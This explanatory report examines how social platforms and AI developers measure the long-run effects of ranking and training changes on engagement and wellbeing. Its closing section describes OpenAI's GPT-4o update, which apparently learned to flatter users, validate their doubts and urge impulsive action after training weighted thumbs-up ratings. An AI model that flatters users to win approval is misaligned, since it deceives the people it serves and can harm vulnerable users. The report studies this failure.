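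Removing an algorithm may also change little because users keep following the accounts it led them to, as a later experiment on X suggests. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports randomly assigning 4,965 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on opinions. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

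A holdout that takes a feature away from existing users can miss effects it has already had on them. To measure those effects, a company would need to keep some new users from ever getting the feature. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing in either direction, and none on which party people supported, though party support may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

The month a test runs in can also matter. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but increase them in about a third of the months. If the model is right, a one-month test could get the sign of the average effect wrong, however many people took part.

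### Why wellbeing rarely decides a launch

Suppose an effect has had time to develop. A company still needs enough people to see it, and for a comparison of two equal groups the usual rule is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The 16 comes from two conventions. The experimenter accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. The experimenter also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which adds 0.84. The sum is 2.8, its square is 7.84, and comparing two groups doubles that to about 16.

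Wellbeing also has to come from a survey, and most users ignore surveys. The last column assumes that 2% respond.

| Effect on wellbeing | What it corresponds to | Answers per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Four weeks off Facebook in 2018 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | The top of the usual range for ranking changes | 6,400 | 320,000 |
| 0.01 | A small ranking effect | 160,000 | 8 million |
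| 0.006 | A tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020 | 444,000 | 22 million |

The last row is probably closest to everyday product work, because a new weight on comments is a much smaller change than giving up Facebook. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people about "meaningful social interactions" would probably not have detected most effects of this size.

Because measuring clicks doesn't require a survey, a team with 8 million users in each group can detect a change in clicks of about 0.0014 standard deviations. That is one-seventh of the smallest change in wellbeing it can reliably detect. A version that slightly raises clicks and slightly harms wellbeing will therefore tend to look like a clear success.

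The biggest platforms could run larger surveys. Two groups of 8 million are about 1% of the 1.4 billion people who used Facebook daily in early 2018, and one person's answer can count towards every test she is in. Even so, an internal Facebook document from 2020, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". The 2% who answer may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. Short tests would also need far more people. If wellbeing responded at the same pace as daily use, only 28% of the effect would be visible on day 14, and detecting it then would take 13 times as many people, or about 105 million per group for an eventual effect of 0.01.

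Questions about specific experiences are more likely to show an effect than questions about general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't measurably change. One platform told the earlier workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to raise teenagers' general wellbeing.

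A company also needs fewer answers if it knows which users to ask. If a change harms a tenth of users by 0.1 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and the company needs 160,000 answers per group to detect it. If it can identify the vulnerable tenth in advance and ask only them, it needs 1,600 per group.

### Predicting the long run from early measures

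Companies that don't want to wait try to forecast instead. The best-known method is the surrogate index, from the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues. A company first takes historical data on users whose later behaviour it already knows, and fits a model that predicts the long-run outcome from early measures. It then applies the model to each user in a new test, and the estimate is

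long-run effect = average prediction in group B − average prediction in group A

Suppose each extra active day in a user's first two weeks is associated with five more active days over the following six months. If a new ranking raises active days in the first two weeks by 0.1 per user, the index predicts a gain of 0.5 active days per user over those six months.

Besides a random split, the method requires surrogacy. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains, once you know a user's early measures and background, knowing which version she had must not help you predict her long-run outcome, so the whole effect has to pass through the early measures. The method also requires comparability, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes as short-term and long-term measures having the same relationship in the historical data as in the new test.

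In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. The index did less well at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that it identified 65% of the changes that would have passed a two-month test, and that 79% of the changes it identified would have passed that test. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to gain as much from two-week tests as from two-month ones.

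Those figures are compatible with the 95% agreement in launch decisions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tests, the two-month result would approve 100 changes. The index approves 65 of them, misses 35 and wrongly approves 17 others. It still agrees with the longer test 948 times out of 1,000, mostly on changes that both reject. High agreement on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a method handles unusual ones well.

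People with plenty of free time tend to be active both this week and next year, so a model fitted to historical data will overstate how much this week's activity affects next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring hidden causes like free time leads to such overestimates, and that a change can even raise early engagement while lowering retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In Pandora's advertising test, several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-run effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

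Companies can avoid many long tests by learning from past experiments. If earlier ranking changes that raised sessions by 1% in two weeks also raised daily users by 0.5% in six months, the company can predict that a new change's six-month effect on daily users will be half its two-week effect on sessions. This method needs at least as many past long experiments as there are early measures used in the prediction, and few companies have enough.

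Chance can also make early results seem to predict later ones. A group that happens to include keener users will score higher at both two weeks and six months, even if the change did nothing. Across many small tests, this alone produces a convincing correlation between early and late results. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment in two and take the early result from one half and the late result from the other, so that the same chance differences between users don't affect both.

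Either approach can fail on a new kind of change. The workshop participants warned that a formula learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking. One gave an example in which people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. If a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity rises, but the people who return because of the notification aren't there for the reasons that made day-7 activity a good predictor.

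Facebook's missing quality terms would probably have made an index misleading too. People who see more posts in a month are usually keen users who stay, so a model fitted to ordinary behaviour would predict a good outcome from the 0.4% increase. The prediction's margin of error could also be narrow, because it doesn't include the chance that the relationship between seeing more posts and staying has changed. Participants generally preferred the simpler method of assuming that the later effect on the outcome they cared about would have the same sign as the early one. They found this hard to beat, though it would also have failed in Facebook's case.

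### When the people who leave are different

Long tests lose people, and the ones who leave are rarely typical. Imagine two groups of 1,000 users. In each, 500 heavy users spend 60 minutes a day on an app and 500 light users spend 10, for an average of 35. A new ranking makes 200 light users in group B quit and changes nothing else. Total use in group B falls by 6%, but the average among those who remain rises to

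(500 × 60 + 300 × 10) ÷ 800 ≈ 41 minutes

A dashboard that averages over active users would show an 18% improvement. The company can correct this by averaging over everyone it originally assigned and counting those who quit as zero minutes, which gives 33 minutes.

That correction doesn't work for wellbeing. Someone who deletes the app can't be counted as having zero happiness. She may well be happier, but she is no longer there to answer the survey. The X experiment had a mild version of this problem: 22.7% of participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. If the extra dropouts differed from everyone else by a full standard deviation, they would shift the average by about 0.02 standard deviations, too little to explain the 0.12 change in political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues also checked and found that dropout didn't drive the results. But in a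 study looking for a wellbeing effect of 0.01, the same imbalance could create a bias larger than the effect.

Google's long-term ad studies followed browser cookies, so they lost track of people who deleted theirs. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this loss can't explain the learning they measured, because they see no obvious reason for ad quality to predict which cookies survive.

A one-week test includes only people who visit that week, so it has too many heavy users and misses most people who visit only once a month. A longer test includes more of these occasional visitors but also gives more people time to leave.

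### What more users and computing can speed up

More users reduce random error and make it possible to study small groups. More computing power lets a company fit better forecasts and correct for the noise in past experiments. Both can make an uncertain two-week result precise, but the result still covers only two weeks.

Adding users to a test doesn't make people tire of clickbait sooner. Changes in habits, renewals, seasonal effects and publishers' responses also take time to appear. A forecast can replace a long test only if someone has already run a long test of a similar change. The notification test needed a year and the quality holdout needed two, although each had a clear result within weeks.

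A company doesn't have to delay every launch, however. It can ship a change to almost everyone, keep a small random group on the old version, and run many such holdouts at once. These holdouts can reveal mistakes the company would otherwise miss, but only late, so their usefulness depends on whether the company can still reverse the change. That is harder with AI assistants, which are often rebuilt several times within a year.

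## What did platforms optimise instead, and what limited the change?

Most platforms have kept ranking by predicted engagement and added other terms to the formula, as YouTube did with valued watchtime. Staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe agreed that engagement ranking brings people back more often, and that the right additions can raise retention further. The public evidence is much better for some additions than others.

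### Predicted survey answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys. These work much like YouTube's. A model trained on a small random sample of answers predicts the rest, and the ranking function uses the predictions. Because the company chooses whom to ask, it can reach people who never like or comment on anything. It can also ask about things a like leaves unclear, such as whether someone who liked a photo of a singer at the Grammys cares about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

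The predictions are weak. At one platform, they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people actually gave, which means they accounted for 0.2² = 4% of the variation. They can still be useful, because a ranking system chooses from many candidates. If predictions and satisfaction both follow a bell curve, the item with the highest prediction will on average be better than a random one by

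0.2 × (average of the highest of n random draws)

in standard deviations. With 100 candidates the highest draw averages about 2.5, so the chosen item is about 0.5 standard deviations better. A perfect model would gain 2.5.

The wording of the question matters too. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and several participants said it is hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered five options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that people who liked a video could show how much they liked it. Some companies tried different wordings until they found an innocuous question whose answers matched their existing quality measures, which gave them a more acceptable reason to demote posts that scored poorly on those measures.

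In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. There is less evidence on retention. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence. A correlation is also weaker evidence than a test in which a company adds the survey term for some users and measures whether they return more often.

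### A questionnaire in a video app

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system that engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou built and that can use very few survey answers. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" below the video as it plays, but only after the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it. The viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

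The app asks on about 0.5% of views, and people tap on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. A million views therefore yield at most

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 100 answers

but a million records of how long people watched. In a model trained on both together, the behaviour would drown out the answers.

EASQ keeps the behavioural and survey signals apart by giving the model two branches on top of shared layers. The main branch learns from behaviour such as watching and liking, while the survey branch learns only from the questionnaire. Training the survey branch can adjust a small set of extra weights but not the shared layers. The main branch uses the output of those weights but can't change them.

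A further training step, adapted from a method for tuning language models called direct preference optimisation, carries the survey's lessons into the main branch. It takes one video that got a good answer and one that got a worse answer, and applies

penalty = −log σ(0.1 × (gap in main branch − gap in survey branch))

Each gap is the log of that branch's score for the better video minus the log of its score for the worse one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the main branch scores the better video further above the worse one. In the live app, only the main branch ranks videos, so the answers affect what people see only through training.

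Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two parts of its service.

| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" measure | +0.929% | +0.531% |
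| "Dissatisfied" measure | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Engagement and satisfaction rose together, which is good evidence that the two need not conflict. Views rose more than watch time, so time per view fell slightly, by about 0.4% in the second setting. A system that only kept people on each video for longer would have increased it.

Li and colleagues conclude that EASQ leads to "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". They base this on increases in time in the app and watch time, which are short-term behaviour. Retention is a more relevant measure, but it rose by only 0.042%. If ranking changes show about 15% of their effect on daily use after a week, as the half-life of one month implies, that gain might eventually reach 0.28%. This assumes that the effect stays positive, which a seven-day test can't establish. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, the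 effect changed sign only after the first month.

The questionnaire also has to measure something that watch time misses. The engineers compared answers with behaviour and found that people who answered "satisfied" showed more positive behaviour than usual on the same video, while people who answered "dissatisfied" showed less. This suggests that people don't tap at random, but it is weak evidence that their answers correct for what behavioural data miss. The answers add most when someone watches a video to the end but says she is dissatisfied with it. Because the app asks during the video, the answers can't show whether she later regretted the whole session.

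### Quality scores

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. Some scores come from paid raters or models trained on their labels, and others from simple rules. Facebook has scored websites by how much traffic they get independently and how well connected they are to the rest of the web. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. A platform then adds the score to its ranking function, usually to push down bad items.

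Quality scores have the strongest public evidence of raising long-term use, mainly from Facebook's two-year holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos. Both companies lost some activity at first. Many workshop participants had found that low-quality items tend to attract more engagement, especially in politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found the same pattern using the company's own quality scores.

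Outsiders can't easily tell from the posts people see whether engagement and quality conflict. Suppose a post needs a combined engagement and quality score of 10 to enter a feed. A post that scores low on engagement then gets in only if it scores high on quality, and vice versa. Engagement and quality will therefore seem negatively correlated among the posts in the feed, even if they are unrelated among all posts.

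The same problem affects comparisons with chronological feeds. When Meta moved volunteers to such feeds in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds ranked posts on measures of quality as well as engagement, and the change weakened both, so the rise doesn't show that ranking by engagement favours trustworthy sources.

### Approval across a divide

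Instead of paying raters, a company can judge an item's quality by who approves of it. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side. To do this, the company needs to know how the same people responded to many items, so it can tell which people usually disagree.

The best-known use is Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, in which Twitter users write and rate corrections to other people's posts. Leaving out some terms, Twitter's model treats each rating as

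rating = note's general helpfulness + rater's position × note's slant

It estimates all three from the ratings and shows notes with high general helpfulness. In this invented example, 80 raters lean one way (position +1) and 20 lean the other (position −1).

| Note | Helpful, say the 80 | Helpful, say the 20 | Simple average | Slant | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe with a fact in it | 90% | 20% | 76% | 35 | 55% |
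| Plain correction | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |

The simple average ranks the jibe first because the larger group likes it. The model counts that enthusiasm as an effect of slant, so it ranks the plain correction first. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated the notes the model selected as more helpful, and that those notes did more to correct false beliefs.

A drawback of the rule is that a true note will score badly if one side refuses to accept it. The evidence also comes from comments and notes, where quality is fairly easy to define. It doesn't show that ranking a whole feed this way would leave people more satisfied.

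### User controls

Buttons such as "see less like this" let people correct their feeds, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users used such controls, not counting choosing whom to follow. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making the controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. According to MLex (2026), lawyers for US states presented internal documents to a jury in August 2026 as evidence that only a small share of teenagers on Instagram had adopted its safety tools.

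Defaults make a much larger difference. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. So the 0.72% doesn't show that everyone else was happy to see like counts, and the 35% may include many people who never noticed the change.

A company can still learn from the few people who use controls. Facebook users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, but the company trained a model on signals such as taps on the X in the corner of a post to predict what everyone else would dislike. In a 2022 analysis, using these predictions raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Some people report or hide posts to hurt a rival or a cause they oppose, so platforms limit how much any one person's signals count.

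### Predicting whether people will come back

All these signals are proxies for a better long-term result, and some companies have tried to train on that result more directly. This is hard because a return visit comes late and has many causes. YouTube's learned ranking function partly addresses this by adding up predicted satisfaction over later visits.

Netflix engineers described another approach in a 2024 post on the company's technology blog. They would like to reward recommendations that keep people subscribed, but people cancel for reasons unrelated to recommendations, and most members are not close to cancelling in any given month. So the engineers reward each recommendation according to what the member does with it. They treat finishing a season quickly as a good sign and giving a show a thumbs-down after finishing it as a bad one. A member who stops a film after ten minutes may have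 given up on it or gone to bed. Since people may take weeks to finish a series, the engineers use other models to predict feedback that hasn't arrived yet.

Netflix published its reasoning but not the weights, and did not report how much the method improved retention. Its account credibly describes how the company designs its rewards, but is weak evidence that they work.

X has published even less about its stated goal. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk said it would try to maximise "unregretted user minutes". In January 2025 he wrote that the platform was promoting too much negativity, which raised the time people spent but not the time they were glad to have spent. He did not explain how X would measure regret, and the weights X published in August 2026 don't show how either. They include a large negative weight on "not interested", but that signal reflects someone rejecting a post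 on sight and doesn't show whether they later regretted their time on X.

A company can also try to clean up the engagement data it already has. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then 3,864 more about clicking on things they were unsure of. Nearly all said they had done this. Many also described continuing with an item after realising they didn't want it, which the researchers call tolerance. A system that counts clicks would treat this as interest. On a video platform with millions of users, the researchers relabelled such behaviour as a weaker signal, and the share of people who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%.

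That is the largest gain across several deployments, and it covers only the next day. Zou and colleagues also note that people may return from habit or because they have no good alternative. Still, the test supports the idea that some engagement wastes people's time and that removing it from the training data can help the company too.

### Why the old measures kept their influence

Collecting more survey answers would not remove the bias that arises if satisfied and dissatisfied people respond at different rates. Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied viewers answer, compared with 1% of dissatisfied viewers. Two thirds of the answers will then be positive. An engineer who knew those rates could recover the true share by giving each dissatisfied answer twice the weight. But the company doesn't know whether the people who didn't answer were satisfied, so it has to estimate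 the rates from other information about them.

Creators adapt as well. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. People who make a living this way will study any new measure. A survey of random viewers is harder to manipulate than a like count, but a creator on Kuaishou could still ask viewers to tap "satisfied" eight seconds into a video. An ordinary A/B test would miss any resulting change in what creators make.

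A company may also limit its use of a measure that works. Facebook demoted posts that users called bad for the world, then weakened the demotion because it led people to open the site less often. In a November 2025 filing, lawyers for American school districts alleged that this was part of a pattern. They accused Meta of blocking tests of safety features that it feared would harm growth, and of knowingly showing teenagers more harmful content by optimising for their engagement. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025).

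### Project Mercury

The same filing disclosed that Meta had run its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then ended the work and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about cigarettes.

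Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that Stone replied that the study had found only that quitting Facebook improved the mood of people who already thought it was harming them. People who expect a break to help may say that it did, regardless of how the app was affecting them. Legal Reader quotes Stone as also saying that Mercury was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome this problem, and that Meta stopped because they could not.

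The objection is serious for a study in which one group knows it has given something up, but it doesn't justify Stone's claim that the result shows nothing about the effect of using Facebook. In the larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having both groups deactivate, and still found a small improvement. Meta took part in that study, which also counts against the idea that it suppressed all such research.

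The tobacco comparison is hard to judge because the reported extracts from Mercury don't include the size of the effect. An average effect as small as the one in the published experiment would not support the comparison. But a few people can be seriously harmed even if the average effect is small. The published experiment also studied adults, whereas the lawsuits are mainly about children and teenagers. When the filing became public, the underlying Meta documents were still sealed, so outsiders could not check either side's account of why the work ended.

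### What the American cases have changed

Several of these lawsuits have now reached verdicts or settlements. In Los Angeles, a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child won $6 million from Meta and Google. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies had appealed by July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the mental health harms of its apps. A judge later added $567 million and required measures to protect young users (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*).

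The largest case ended in a settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge has approved the agreement, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

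Other cases continue. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that Florida was still suing Meta in November, while Texas had settled separately for $1 billion. TikTok has settled with Alabama on terms that Keller considers weaker than Meta's. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube also settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, but about 1,200 districts still had claims in May, according to Claims Journal (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expects the next school district trial, over schools in Tucson, in January 2027.

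The states limited teenagers' use directly instead of asking Meta to adopt a better ranking signal. Teenagers get a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Making these the default is sensible because few people change their settings. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers. In Instagram's own test, hiding like counts slightly reduced negative comparison but did not measurably change wellbeing. Meta must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. Chronological feeds have reduced the time adults spend on platforms, but have also shown them more untrustworthy content.

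The settlement also requires pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). If many teenagers close the app at the first pause, that will be the sign of impulsive use that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested looking for. An independent auditor and the states will assess how well the measures work.

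Competition may limit even these changes. If TikTok, YouTube and other rivals accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Until then, Meta only has to apply the weaker limits, partly because teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

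## What happened when ChatGPT was tuned on user ratings, and what did developers change?

OpenAI found a mistake in ChatGPT over a weekend, whereas social platforms took months or years to find most of theirs. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time. It started moving them back the following Monday because the new version flattered them. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, for example, the model replied that the idea "has potential". It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

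OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and followed it on 2 May with the longer post that describes how it trains and tests its models. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which first appeared in The New York Times. Some employees spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

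### How training tipped towards flattery

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply.

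An invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose training scores each reply as

score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user approval

where w is the share of the weight that goes to user approval. Someone asks about the cereal café, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one.

| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Score if w is 0.2 | Score if w is 0.4 |
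|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 0.2 to w, the candid reply still wins when an engineer tests either change alone, but the flattering reply wins when both are made, because together they push w past one third, where the order flips. Reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely wherever users approve of it.

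OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the real weights or said what its primary signal measured, so outsiders can't check the explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that the teams that examined the model found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two explanations are compatible, since putting more weight on one signal leaves less for the others.

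A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes a larger source of user approval in GPT-4o's training than the thumbs data. ChatGPT shows users two replies and asks which they prefer, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data distilled from their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The Journal credits it with much of the model's appeal, but prerelease versions that OpenAI trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. If the report is right, the thumbs data strengthened an existing influence.

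### A good test result and a doubtful review

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions. They kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested those on some users. Staff called the winner HH. OpenAI has said publicly that the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

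Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, described on the record how OpenAI came to track return visits. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues, who were more used to judging research demonstrations, asked him why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. Bing had chosen a similar measure, sessions per user, because a broken search engine did not raise it. If the four employees are right, HH raised OpenAI's version of this measure, and the company withdrew HH anyway.

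Before the launch, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". One member told the reporters that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI says that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, that their concern was more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

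Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal review. If it did, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, not just vague unease. The company admits it had to choose between positive test results and its testers' subjective doubts, and that launching was "the wrong call".

The A/B test itself worked. It measured whether people liked each version and, according to the employees, whether they came back, and HH probably did win on both. But no launch test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good because they were not broad or deep enough to catch it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered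 direct harm by malicious users. Sycophancy was already known and measurable, since Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, had developed a test for it in 2022.

The A/B test also measured thumbs-ups, which the training had rewarded. A model trained this way will probably get more of them from test users, whether or not its answers have improved. Such a result confirms that the training worked as designed, but provides very little evidence about whether the company chose the right thing to reward.

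### Did users dislike the new version?

In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That fits the timing poorly, because complaints about the flattery began at once and OpenAI had decided by the Sunday that the model was not good enough. A likelier explanation is that critics and raters were judging different things. Someone who taps the thumbs-up is reacting to one reply, often about their own idea, while someone who asks about soggy cereal as a joke is checking whether the model will praise anything.

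It is also unclear how many people disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, but OpenAI has published no survey or ratings showing that users in general turned against it. OpenAI withdrew HH because its behaviour fell short of the company's expectations. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings and return visits can favour a model that breaks its developer's rules, but much weaker evidence that people liked HH at first and regretted it later.

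### The version OpenAI restored

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It restored GG, the version it had released in late March, which it described as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

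Altman criticised the updates in public, so this part of the story doesn't rest only on anonymous employees. It means the rollback removed the worst of ChatGPT's flattery but left users with a milder form.

HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain harm that stretched over a spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back every day for many hours, and a company that counts return visits would have recorded them as satisfied customers. The cases have no comparison group, though, and among hundreds of millions of users some would have had a crisis anyway.

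OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. An average is unlikely to reveal harm to groups that make up so small a share of users. If everyone in the smaller group quit, and they had used ChatGPT as often as other people, total use would fall by 0.07%.

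### New reasons to block a launch

On 2 May OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more influence, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

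Under the new rule on blocking, the testers' doubts could have stopped the release of HH. The rule's value depends on how managers apply it, and OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt must be to outweigh a good test result. A sycophancy test is harder to overrule because managers have to justify ignoring its score, but it only covers a fault the company already knows about. The volunteers may help least, because people who sign up to try unreleased models are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and ordinary users had already approved of HH in April.

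OpenAI also said it would change its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Frequent updates make this hard. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, so a finding about how people feel after six months would usually be about a version they no longer use.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model, and it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that clinicians in OpenAI's evaluation found that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about mental health. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over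 a long conversation. An MIT lab also found significant improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Since outside testers and OpenAI's own evaluation agree, the replies probably did improve. None of these assessments tracked how users fared.

### What the companies say they want

On 4 August 2025, three days before GPT-5 was released, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also tracks how often people come back, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful.

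By this standard, an assistant that taught someone to tie a bow tie in a minute would have done well, whereas YouTube's Goodrow wanted the ten-minute video. But OpenAI was inferring usefulness from return visits, an inference HH had questioned three months earlier. Someone may come back because the last answer solved her problem or because it made her feel brilliant, and a count of visits is the same in both cases. OpenAI said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but did not describe the measure.

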